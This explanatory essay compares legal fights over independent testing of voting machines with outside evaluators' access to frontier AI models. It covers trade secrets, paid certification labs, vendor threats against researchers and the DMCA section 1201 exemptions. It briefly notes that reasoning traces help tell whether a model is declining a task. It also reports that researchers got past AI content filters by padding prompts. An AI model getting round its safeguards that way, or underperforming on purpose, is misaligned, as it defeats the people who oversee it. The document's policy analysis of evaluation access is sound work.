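# What disputes over access to voting technology teach about outside access to frontier AI models

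## Who gets to inspect voting systems and AI models?

Most votes in the United States pass through machines that private companies design and sell, and whose inner workings those companies keep confidential. Since 2003, researchers, vendors, election officials and courts have fought over who may examine the machines and what examiners may publish. A similar question now arises over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The few developers that train these models let some outsiders test them, largely on the developers' own terms. The long record of lawsuits, contracts and government reviews from the voting disputes is relevant to how outside access to AI models might work.

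### Machines, tabulators and servers

*Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives the legal definition of a voting system as all the equipment, software and documentation that officials use to define ballots, record and count votes, report results and keep an audit trail. Voters mostly use two kinds of machine. An optical scanner, or tabulator, counts paper ballots that voters have marked by hand or with a ballot-marking device. A direct-recording electronic machine stores the voter's choices directly in computer memory, and some models also print a paper record. Internet voting needs no polling place. The voter's own phone or computer sends an encrypted vote to servers that store and count it. Switzerland and the Australian state of New South Wales have used internet voting.

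The software in a paperless voting machine keeps the only record of the vote. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2007 that a single software flaw in such a machine could cause errors in the outcome that nobody would detect. Wagner preferred to have voters check a paper record of their votes and to have those records routinely audited. Officials can then catch a counting error without reading the software. Outside inspection still matters, because an audit finds a problem only after people have voted.

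### Source code and trade secrets

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the binary code that a machine runs. An outsider who has only the machine can watch how it behaves and try to work backwards from the binary, which is slow. Reading the source code is far quicker, though reading alone does not settle much. *Transparency and Evaluation* (Hall, 2006) lists what a serious examiner needs: the complete code, the tools to compile it, design documents, and the right to copy and modify the program for testing. The examiner should also compare the compiled result with the software on machines in the field, because otherwise nobody knows whether the reviewed code is the code that counts the votes.

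Vendors treat source code as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it and that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it confidential. IPWatchdog's *Private Election Companies Should Have Benefit of Trade Secrets* (2013) argued that a company has less reason to invest in new software if its rivals can take the work on the day of release. It conceded that secrecy would be less necessary if governments built the equipment themselves.

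Vendors also cite security as a reason not to publish their code. Three for-profit companies dominate the American market, and Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks' publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025) reported that manufacturers show their code to testers but do not post it because they fear exposing vulnerabilities. Hall called this "security through obscurity" and noted that computer scientists had long discredited the principle. VotingWorks, a non-profit vendor, puts all its code online so that outsiders can point out flaws and the company can fix them. Votebeat reported that VotingWorks had contracts with five Mississippi counties and at least 40 towns in New Hampshire. These contracts show that a vendor can publish its code and still find buyers, but they are weaker evidence on whether a company with shareholders would invest in software that its competitors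 could read.

Courts have tended to side with the vendors. Judges in North Carolina and Florida held that election companies could keep their trade secrets even after their equipment had problems, IPWatchdog reported, so the opposing side in a lawsuit could not get the source code. Some legislatures have favored access instead. California gives its secretary of state the right to demand a vendor's source code, and North Carolina requires vendors to deposit theirs with an independent agent, according to *Transparency Is the Best Policy*, a law journal article on Georgia's voting software. Such laws may have little effect if they are not enforced, however. Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's elections board, told the same House subcommittee in 2007 that North Carolina was not enforcing its deposit requirement.

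Some critics of secrecy favour disclosure that would still give vendors some protection from competitors. Princeton CITP's *On open source vs. disclosed source voting systems* (2009) argued that vendors should publish their code "as in a book", for anyone to read. Unlike an open-source licence, this need not give competitors any right to reuse the code. Hall (2007) likewise expected the best solution to combine a high level of public disclosure with protection for manufacturers' trade secrets.

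### Certification by laboratories that vendors pay

Official testing of American voting systems began as a private arrangement. The Federal Election Commission issued voluntary standards in 1990, and in 1994 the National Association of State Election Directors started a programme to test systems against them. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to take over the standards and the testing. States may ignore the federal programme, but Shanton cites a 2020 EAC count in which 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some or all of it.

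A vendor that wants certification registers with the EAC and applies to have a system tested. It chooses and pays an EAC-accredited laboratory. The laboratory reviews the source code, simulates attacks (a recent addition) and then tests the system against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, a published standard. The laboratory reports to the EAC, whose executive director or a delegate decides whether to certify the system. The vendor must also deposit the software in an approved repository, so that officials can later check that machines in use run the certified version. The standard changes slowly. Of the 88 systems on the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* list in January 2026, only two had passed under the guidelines the commission adopted in 2021.

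The weak point is that vendors pay the laboratories that test their systems. Wagner told Congress that a laboratory which depends on vendors for its business has a "perverse incentive" to put their interests above the public's, and proposed that the EAC collect fees from vendors and hire the laboratories itself. The EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the commission has no authority to collect such money, but would assign laboratories directly if Congress granted that power. It also says that a laboratory that breaks the rules risks its accreditation, and that many other industries let manufacturers contract with their testers. Vendors were still choosing their laboratories in November 2025, when the EAC's *Approval of Hart InterCivic, Inc. Verity Vanguard 1.1 Testing Application Package* (2025) recorded that Hart had selected SLI Compliance. Each laboratory also depends on a handful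 of customers, since the EAC's list names fewer than ten manufacturers. Clear Ballot, itself a vendor, mentions only two accredited laboratories.

For years the public could not judge how well the laboratories worked. Hall described how non-disclosure agreements with the vendors covered everything the laboratories produced under the state directors' programme. *Unlike Ballots, EAC Shouldn't Be Secretive* (Burstein and Hall, 2007) quoted a laboratory representative who told the EAC that vendors "own" the test results.

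Such secrecy hid failures at Ciber, a testing laboratory in Colorado. The EAC stopped Ciber from testing new systems in the summer of 2006, but the public did not learn of this until the following January, when *The New York Times* published *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007). Federal officials had found that Ciber was not following its quality-control procedures and could not document that it was running all the required tests. Burstein and Hall calculated that nearly 70 per cent of registered voters in the 2006 general election had voted on equipment that Ciber had passed. Kellner told Congress that the vendor ES&S had asked New York to waive a source-code requirement, arguing that its system had already been certified under an older standard with the same requirement. Kellner asked how the system had passed, and learned that Ciber had never tested for that requirement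 and had not mentioned the omission in its report.

The EAC disputed part of this account. In Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007), it replied that nobody had "de-certified" Ciber, whose application was still under review, and that test reports would go online. The EAC ended the application in June 2007, saying Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff. Burstein and Hall had complained that the EAC's new policy kept test plans secret and released reports only for systems that passed, but the EAC now lists test plans, test reports and denials of certification among the documents it posts. It still withholds source code, saying the federal Trade Secrets Act forbids its release.

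### What an outsider can see of an AI model

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could use it without paying to train it. Developers of closed models therefore guard the weights and let the public use the model only through an interface, by sending it text or other input and receiving its output.

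*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's internal activity in full and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what it can be made to do. Some evaluators with black-box access also see the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which the model writes out before its answer. A trace can help an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it.

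Evaluators can also use information from outside the model. Training data can help them interpret test results, and company records describe internal tests and the safeguards around the model. Anthropic gave the non-profit evaluator METR a private version of a risk report and extensive other non-public data when METR reviewed part of the report (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

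How much access outside researchers need depends on the question they are studying. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Several commenters told the agency that assessing malicious use could require much more. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, also found that the access needed varies by research area. The paper recommends structured access, in which a controlled interface gives researchers the minimum they need without handing over the model.

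### Four routes to access

In both fields outsiders have four ways in.

- Uninvited research is testing without the permission of the company or authority responsible. In 2006 computer scientists at Princeton showed how to tamper with a Diebold voting machine that the company had not given them.
- Contracted access rests on an agreement with the company or authority, usually with limits on publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of an employee.
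- Ordered access is access that a court, regulator or government buyer compels. California's secretary of state had researchers examine the machines of several vendors in 2007.
- Mandated publication is a legal duty to put source code and documents where anyone may study them. Swiss federal rules impose this on internet voting systems.

American testing laboratories have contracted access because the vendor chooses the laboratory, even in states that require certification before a system can be sold. VotingWorks fits none of the four types of access because no law requires it to publish.

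In both voting technology and frontier AI, a few companies control systems with large public consequences, and outsiders need the companies' help or a legal order to check their claims. The companies also give the same reasons for secrecy. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Voting vendors had given both reasons to California legislators twenty years earlier. The similarity is only partial, if only because AI models have no equivalent of paper ballots that can be recounted to check the result.

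### Timeline

- July 2003: Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities publish an analysis of Diebold's source code.
- September 2006: Princeton researchers publish their attack on a Diebold machine.
- January 2007: The EAC's full certification programme takes effect.
- August 2007: California decertifies machines from Diebold, Sequoia and ES&S, as reported in Nextgov's *Voting under a cloud of suspicion* (2007).
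- March 2015: Researchers report a flaw in iVote, the internet voting system of New South Wales.
- October 2015: The Librarian of Congress adopts a copyright exemption for security research that covers voting machines.
- March 2019: Researchers report a flaw in Swiss Post's internet voting system.
- January 2021: A team working for allies of Donald Trump copies voting software in Coffee County, Georgia.
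- March 2024: Researchers publish *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.
- July 2025: The EAC certifies the first voting system under its 2021 guidelines.
- 12 September 2026: Sam Altman pledges that OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators, a promise recounted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- 18 September 2026: More than 100 signatories back the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).
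- September 2026: AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces METR's employee-like access.
- 5 November 2026: METR publishes, with redactions, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors.

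## What happened to people who tested voting machines uninvited?

Researchers without a vendor's permission used leaked code, got a machine from a private source, or bought machines on eBay. Vendors disputed the findings, and several threatened legal action. In India the police arrested a researcher. Few of these disputes reached a judge, and none of those judges ruled that testing a voting machine was illegal. But a threat could stop a project without a lawsuit, usually because a college or county gave in.

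### Diebold's source code, 2003

By the summer of 2003, the source code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS, a paperless touchscreen voting machine, had appeared on the internet. Bev Harris, who wrote a book on electronic voting, announced the find. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) examined a version from April 2002 that ran to 49,609 lines. Thirty-seven states used Diebold's systems at the time.

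A voter activated the machine with a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip, and the machine canceled the card when the voter had finished. The software had no cryptographic check that a card was genuine, so a voter could program cards at home and use them to vote several times or end the election early. When a machine exchanged data with the election office, neither end verified the other. The researchers judged the system "far below even the most minimal security standards applicable in other contexts". They added that an outsider could have discovered and carried out even the most serious of these attacks without the source code, in which case keeping the code secret had done little to protect voters.

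Two days after the study's first release, Diebold's *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) objected that the researchers had run old software on an ordinary personal computer. Diebold said that real terminals had no keyboard or internet connection, that any results they sent by modem were unofficial, and that officials tested the software before and after each election. It argued that critics who wanted every component to resist attack were ignoring the surrounding safeguards. In August, Diebold's *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* complained that Avi Rubin, one of the study's four authors, had held a financial interest in a competitor, VoteHere, and a seat on its advisory board.

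Maryland then commissioned its own reviews from the firms SAIC and RABA, and Ohio commissioned one from Compuware. According to Kohno and colleagues, these reviews supported the original findings and showed that many of the flaws persisted in newer versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought. RABA's testers altered smartcards in a mock election so that one voter could vote more than once. The flaws in newer versions largely answer the objection about old software. Rubin's stake in VoteHere also matters less, because Maryland had paid for the machines and had no reason to want them to fail.

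### Diebold's leaked emails, 2003–2004

Diebold's legal threats that year concerned a different leak. According to the company, a hacker broke into its computers in March 2003 and took an archive of internal emails. The archive held more than 13,000 emails, including some in which employees acknowledged problems with the machines. An anonymous source gave it to Wired News (Zetter, 2004, *Diebold Loses Key Copyright Case*). Nelson Pavlosky and Luke Smith, two students at Swarthmore College, put the archive online.

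Diebold wrote to the internet providers that hosted or linked to the emails, including Swarthmore and a non-profit called Online Policy Group. It did not sue the students. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, shields a provider from a copyright suit if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. Removing the material is therefore the safe choice for a provider, whether or not the complaint is sound.

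Swarthmore made the students take the emails down. Diebold later pointed out, in its *Memorandum in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that its notice to the college had named a different website and that Swarthmore had acted "on its own accord". The college's lawyers had advised that even a link to the emails might infringe copyright. Online Policy Group refused to comply with Diebold's demand. Its provider had warned that it might have to disconnect the group, but agreed to wait for a court to rule.

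The students and Online Policy Group sued Diebold. The company replied that the emails were stolen, that they included trade secrets and employees' home addresses, and that the students had published the whole archive without analysis. In November 2003, when copies were widely available, Diebold withdrew its notices and promised not to sue over the emails.

The plaintiffs' claim for damages went ahead. In September 2004 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented at least some of the emails as infringing its copyright. Judge Fogel wrote that "no reasonable copyright holder" could have believed that copyright protected emails about possible technical problems with the machines. Diebold might have lost customers who learned of those problems, but copyright law does not exist to prevent such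 losses. In his view, Diebold had used the DMCA "to suppress publication of embarrassing content".

Diebold agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees. It was the first company that a court had held liable under this part of the DMCA, according to *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had represented the plaintiffs for free.

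The victory helped publishers more than researchers. The judge ruled on takedown notices over leaked emails and did not consider whether outsiders may analyse a vendor's source code or test its machines. He also left open whether copyright protected any emails that contained only proprietary code.

### The Princeton study, 2006

Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) obtained an AccuVote-TS from a private party, which let them study the hardware as well as the software. They found that an attacker with one minute's access to the machine or its memory card could install malicious code. That code could move votes between candidates and alter the machine's logs and counters to match. It could also spread to other machines through the memory cards that election workers carry between them. The team built working demonstrations of attacks, some of which earlier researchers had described on paper.

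Diebold called the Princeton study "unrealistic and inaccurate". It said that the machine's security software was two generations old, that the researchers had ignored the numbered seals and tape that would reveal tampering, and that a virus was irrelevant because the machine never joins a network. The researchers replied in Princeton CITP's *Refuting Diebold's Response* that officials had used the same version in national elections and that Diebold had called it secure at the time. They added that the main attack didn't require removing any screws, and that the virus needed no network because it spread on memory cards.

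Diebold also listed the encryption and other features in its current software. The Princeton researchers noted that Diebold had not claimed these features would stop the attacks. They could not test whether the features would do so without the current version, and they accused Diebold of still trying to prevent outside studies. By the end of the exchange, the older machine had been discredited, but the Princeton team had not examined the newer one.

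### Sequoia and the licence clause, 2008

Union County, New Jersey, wanted its voting machines studied, against the wishes of the vendor, Sequoia. County officials had found that some of their Sequoia AVC Advantage machines reported wrong party totals in the presidential primary of 5 February 2008. State officials said the error did not affect the recorded votes. Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing buttons in an unusual order, according to eWeek's *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure*. The county clerk, Joanne Rajoppi, persuaded the statewide association of clerks to have Ed Felten of the Princeton team study the machines.

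On 14 March, before the county had sent any machine, Sequoia executive Edwin Smith emailed Felten and a Princeton colleague, Andrew Appel. Smith warned that the county would violate its licence if it sent them one, according to the email reproduced in Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia*. Friedman's *Sequoia Voting Systems Threatens Princeton Computer Scientists with Legal Action* reports that Smith also said Sequoia would take steps against publication of its software, the software's behaviour or reports about either. In a two-page letter to Rajoppi, Smith argued that the software was a trade secret that the county could not give to any third party. Sequoia also maintained that federal and state authorities had already tested the machines vigorously.

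The lawsuit threat stopped the study. The *Star-Ledger*'s headline, as quoted on Daily Kos, was "Plan for voting machine probe dropped after lawsuit threat". Felten and Appel never received a machine to test, so they had no findings. Researchers later examined New Jersey's machines under a court order.

Sequoia's claim rested on the way governments buy voting equipment. A county owns the hardware but holds only a licence to use the software, and the licence can limit who else may handle it and for what purpose. Hall found that vendors' contracts often restrict security testing and public disclosure, and can affect what a jurisdiction may tell the public. A licence does not bind a professor who never signed it, which may be why Sequoia also invoked trade secrecy.

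Such a clause gives the vendor considerable power over its customer, because a county that breaks its licence risks a lawsuit from the company it relies on to run the next election. Because Union County backed down, no court decided whether a licence could forbid a public body from having its own machines tested.

### The arrest of Hari Prasad, 2010

Hari Prasad, who ran a technology research firm in Hyderabad, had long questioned the security of India's paperless voting machines. The Election Commission of India insisted that they were tamper-proof. In 2009 it publicly challenged Prasad to prove it wrong but refused to give him a machine, according to EFF (2010). An anonymous source gave him one in 2010.

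Prasad studied the voting machine with Rop Gonggrijp and Alex Halderman, who had worked on the Princeton study. They had agreed to return the machine intact, so they could not extract the source code from its processor. They still found serious vulnerabilities that, according to EFF, would not be difficult to exploit.

In August 2010 police questioned Prasad about the source and arrested him when he refused to name anyone. They alleged that he had stolen the machine from a government office in Mumbai, NDTV reported in *Electronic voting machine stolen, this man blamed*. His foreign colleagues denied the allegation. One of them told NDTV that the arresting officers had promised to leave Prasad alone if he revealed the source.

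Prasad spent a week in custody. The magistrate who released him on bail said the arrest had revealed no offence. Even if the machine had been stolen, the magistrate saw no dishonest intent, because Prasad had been trying to show how to tamper with it. EFF reported that the court also asked the Election Commission to confirm or disprove his claim.

The police then tried to have the bail cancelled. A hearing in December kept Prasad from presenting his work at a security conference. According to EFF, Judge M. L. Tahaliyani criticised the police at that hearing because they had still not established who took the machine. The case was still open then. It was formally about theft, and India's authorities did not charge Prasad with testing a machine or publishing the results. That would have done little to reassure anyone thinking of lending a machine to researchers, because the police had pressed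 hard for the lender's name.

### ES&S and the DEF CON Voting Village, 2018

The Voting Village is a room at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, where visitors can take voting machines apart. Its organisers bought most of their equipment on eBay and at government surplus auctions. *DEF CON 26 Voting Village* (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2018) describes what visitors found in more than 30 pieces of equipment that August. An attacker could hack one high-speed tabulator, used in 23 states, over a network, and the same model still had a critical flaw that the vendor had known about for a decade. Visitors hacked another machine, used in 18 states, in two minutes. Visitors had only public information, and the organisers could not obtain the central systems that prepare ballots and collect results.

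Before the conference, ES&S had written to its customers, warning election officials that unauthorised use of its software violated its licensing agreements, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Tensions Flare as Hackers Root Out Flaws in Voting Machines* (2018). The company conceded that the organisers had bought the hardware legally but accused them of using its software without a licence, SC Magazine reported. Sequoia had directed its licence argument at a customer, whereas ES&S extended it to people who had bought a machine second-hand and had never signed anything. Jake Braun, one of the organisers, disputed this reading of the agreements. ES&S said it had written only because customers had asked what equipment would be at the conference.

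The organisers rejected the threats as "vague and unsupportable" in *Voting Village at DEF CON Promotes Election Security and Integrity* (2018) and announced that they had retained the group Protect Democracy and a Harvard Law School clinic. They also relied on the 2015 copyright exemption for security research.

Four US senators, two from each party, sided with the organisers and told ES&S that they were "disheartened" by its attitude to independent testing, YubaNet reported. ES&S (2018) replied that it already worked with federal laboratories, state examiners and outside experts. It would not give equipment or code to "unvetted, anonymous security researchers", because some of them might be working for foreign intelligence services. The company's security chief, Christopher Wlaschin, said in CyberScoop's *ES&S security lead* that he had seen people at conferences like DEF CON find a flaw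 and then use it to blackmail the manufacturer. He said ES&S could fix flaws found by its own vetted testers before the public heard of them, but could not do this with flaws found at DEF CON.

Dominion, another vendor, raised similar doubts more mildly. In *Byte Back on Election Security* (2018), it told officials that DEF CON attendees pay in cash and may stay anonymous.

The concern about anonymity is reasonable, but ES&S's position went further. When the senators asked whether it would supply machines to qualified researchers who could share their results with the public, ES&S said yes. In the same letter, however, it refused to make any vulnerability findings public, so even researchers who passed its vetting would have had no assurance that they could publish.

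The other common objection was that a conference room is nothing like a polling place, which has locks, seals and trained staff. The National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents states' chief election officials, made this point and added that most of the machines were no longer in use. The organisers answered that all but one model was still in use. Alex Padilla, then California's secretary of state, attended and accepted that the conditions were unrealistic, but thought election officials could still learn a lot from the hackers.

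The event continued despite ES&S's warning, and the organisers published their findings in September 2018. The DEF CON Voting Village (2026) programme for this August included a talk on what election researchers need to know about the DMCA.

### Voatz, 2019–2020

Voatz sells a voting app for phones, so people could test it without leaked code or a second-hand machine. A University of Michigan student examined the app for an undergraduate course on election security. Voatz reported the student to officials in West Virginia, who passed the matter to the FBI, according to CyberScoop's *Voatz urges Supreme Court to not protect ethical research from prosecution*. In late 2019, a federal prosecutor announced that the FBI was looking into "an unsuccessful attempted intrusion" (CoinDesk, 2020). Voatz said it had reported the "ill-advised activity" because it could not tell the students' research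 from a real attack.

In 2020, researchers at MIT published a study describing a number of vulnerabilities in Voatz's system. Voatz disputed their claims, but Trail of Bits, a security firm that Voatz had hired, then audited the system and backed the researchers. CoinDesk reported in September 2020 that the audit had confirmed the researchers' claims. A month later it wrote more cautiously that Trail of Bits had confirmed some of the issues, which still means that Voatz had denied flaws its own auditor later found.

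The dispute reached the US Supreme Court indirectly, through *Van Buren v. United States*, a case decided in June 2021 about how far the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, extends. EFF submitted a brief that described Voatz as aggressive towards good-faith researchers. Voatz, which was not a party to the case, responded with its own brief asking the Court to keep the law broad, so that researchers who tested without authorisation would remain exposed to prosecution. A Voatz spokesperson told CyberScoop, "We're not advocating to limit anyone's freedom" (*Security researchers slam Voatz brief to the Supreme Court on anti-hacking law*).

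In March 2020 HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report flaws to companies, removed Voatz, citing the firm's hostility to researchers.

### Did the threats deter research?

The restrictions on research in these cases came mostly from institutions that wanted to avoid a dispute. Swarthmore removed its students' website before any judge had looked at Diebold's copyright claim, and Union County abandoned its study after a letter and an email. Neither had much to gain from a fight. The courts did little to restrict the work. The one full ruling went against the vendor, and two Indian judges doubted the case against Prasad. Those who held out had legal help. EFF represented Online Policy Group without charge, and the Voting Village had its Harvard clinic.

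It is harder to say how many researchers stayed away, because nobody can count the studies they never began. The brief that criticised Voatz cited few prosecutions of security researchers but a number of police investigations and threatened lawsuits, according to an article carried by Packet Storm. Some researchers also said they had avoided certain kinds of work because of the legal risk. These accounts come from people who wanted the Court to narrow the law. Some established academics carried on. Halderman worked on the Indian machine four years after Diebold attacked the Princeton study. But an undergraduate who learns that the FBI is looking into a classmate's coursework may well be deterred.

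The effect on what researchers could test is better documented. Vendors and election authorities would not hand over current machines, so uninvited testers worked with leaked code, borrowed units and machines bought at auction. Vendors then dismissed the results, saying the equipment was old. Diebold did so in 2003 and again in 2006, and Wlaschin described the machines at DEF CON as "legacy hardware" without the latest updates. The objection was sometimes accurate, but vendors could have removed it by supplying a current machine.

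## Do copyright and hacking laws leave room for independent testing?

American copyright law lets researchers break the digital locks on voting machines they acquired lawfully. AI researchers asked for similar permission in the rulemaking that ended in 2024, but the US Copyright Office refused, finding that AI companies' terms of service, rather than copyright law, were blocking their work. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling narrowed the main federal hacking law, and federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but none of these protections limits what a company can put in a contract.

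### Section 1201 and its three-year exemptions

Diebold's 2003 takedown notices relied on one part of the DMCA. Another part, section 1201, generally makes it unlawful to bypass technology that prevents unauthorised access to a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024). Software counts as a copyrighted work, and the technology may be encryption, a password or a protected chip. A researcher who bypasses one of these to read a voting machine's binary code can therefore break the law without infringing copyright. The copyright owner can sue, and may claim $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving any loss. Bypassing such technology wilfully and for commercial gain is a crime.

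Congress wrote a permanent exception for security testing into the section, but it applies only if the computer's owner or operator authorises the testing. A court must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to protect that owner or operator, or shared them directly with the system's developer. The exception therefore suits a consultant hired by a company better than an academic who plans to publish.

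Other researchers depend on temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Copyright Office invites petitions. A petitioner must show that people want to use a class of works in ways that do not infringe copyright, and that the ban, rather than something else, hinders them or probably will within the next three years. The petitioner must prove each point by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) confirmed in its most recent final rule. Opponents can file objections. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults NTIA and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

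Each exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian adopts it again. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on another network, and Congress restored it by law in 2014. The Office has since made renewal easier. A petitioner now files a short form and swears that the need continues, and the Register recommends renewal unless somebody raises meaningful opposition.

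An exemption covers only the act of breaking the lock, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) noted in an earlier rule. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools for breaking locks, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A researcher may therefore be free to unlock a machine but still risk a lawsuit for publishing the program used to do it.

### The security research exemption since 2015

The exemption that the Librarian adopted in October 2015 covered three groups of products: consumer devices, motor vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. The rule expressly placed voting machines among the consumer devices. It also set several conditions:

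- The researcher had to have acquired the device lawfully.
- The sole purpose had to be good-faith work on security flaws, in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm.
- The researcher had to use the findings primarily to make such devices or their users safer, and could not handle them in a way that helped copyright infringement.
- The work could not violate any other law, including the federal hacking statute.

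Researchers could start studying voting machines immediately, on 28 October 2015, a year before the next presidential election, while those studying cars or medical devices had to wait a year.

The Librarian has loosened the terms since then. The 2018 rule dropped the list of products, so researchers no longer had to ask whether a county's central tabulator or election server counted as a "voting machine". It also dropped the word "controlled" from the description of the test environment. The rule required researchers to get authorisation from the owner or operator of any computer or network they had not acquired. With an app like Voatz's, a researcher may break the locks on a copy installed on their own phone, but needs permission to do the same on the company's server.

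In 2021 the Librarian replaced the condition that the research violate no other law with a notice that the exemption is no defence against claims under other laws. Under the old condition, a researcher found to have broken a hacking law would also have lost the copyright exemption. The Librarian renewed the exemption with the new wording in 2024.

Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, two of the academics who first proposed the exemption, asked for another renewal in August 2026. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) declared that within the past three years copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting software. They added that some software makers had threatened journalists who reported on security research, and that the foundation that runs the DEF CON Voting Village intends to hold it every year if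 the exemption continues. The petition names neither the companies nor the legal claims behind the threats, so it is hard to tell how much the exemption protected Blaze and Bellovin, though it clearly did not prevent the threats. ES&S's warning before the 2018 conference had rested on its software licences, which the exemption does not affect.

The exemption for security research now looks likely to be renewed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew meaningful opposition. So no voting vendor persuaded the Office to reconsider the security research exemption. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

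The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' comments on 22 February 2027. Congress may meanwhile change who runs the process. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. Mullin (2026) opposed the change on behalf of EFF in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*.

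### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned in the previous cycle for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the petition. These supporters also wanted the permission to cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They argued that the existing exemption might not help because it covers security flaws, and a model that discriminates by race may have none. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI.

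The supporters said that AI companies required accounts that they could revoke, limited how many queries a user could send, and used filters to block certain requests or answers. Researchers often got past the filters, they said, by adding text to a prompt so that the filter no longer recognised it. Some had declined to do such work because they feared losing accounts they needed for other research.

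The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app makers), Joint Creators II, and the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors worried that the exemption would extend to players and televisions that contain AI. ACT thought policymakers should settle such questions, and Joint Creators II objected to making new law through a copyright rulemaking while the technology was young. Joint Creators II and the disc licensors also raised the most important objection, that the supporters had not identified a digital lock that blocked them and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use.

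In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with them on that point. She narrowed the request to hosted services such as ChatGPT, because the supporters had shown no harm to research on anything else. Researchers who download an open model can test it on their own computers, without an account that someone could close. The supporters had also borrowed wording from the security exemption to allow testing with the authorisation of a system's owner or operator. Perlmutter pointed out that this would not help them, since their complaint was that they had no authorisation.

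She then considered whether the research infringed copyright. It was unclear whether the testing involved any copying that copyright law restricts. If it did, she thought all four factors in the test for fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, would favour the researchers.

Perlmutter gave two reasons why the petition failed on causation. First, the company running a hosted model controls access to it whatever section 1201 provides, and can suspend users or limit their queries without relying on copyright law. Second, the research probably did not involve circumvention in the legal sense. A prompt that gets past a filter changes what the model produces, but it may not give the user access to any copyrighted program. Other software often sits between the user and the model, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model at all. Perlmutter concluded that "contractual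 terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" were restricting the research.

The supporters had conceded part of this before the decision. In an August letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) and the academics accepted that terms of service are not a technological protection measure and that the exemption would not change those terms. They maintained that terms and technical barriers were connected, because companies often respond to a breach of the terms by imposing such barriers. That fairly describes how a ban works in practice, but the exemption would not have obliged any company to restore an account.

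Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgement on whether the research was desirable, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act. Perlmutter invited the exemption's supporters to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was hindering AI research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that NTIA had reached a different view from the Copyright Office.

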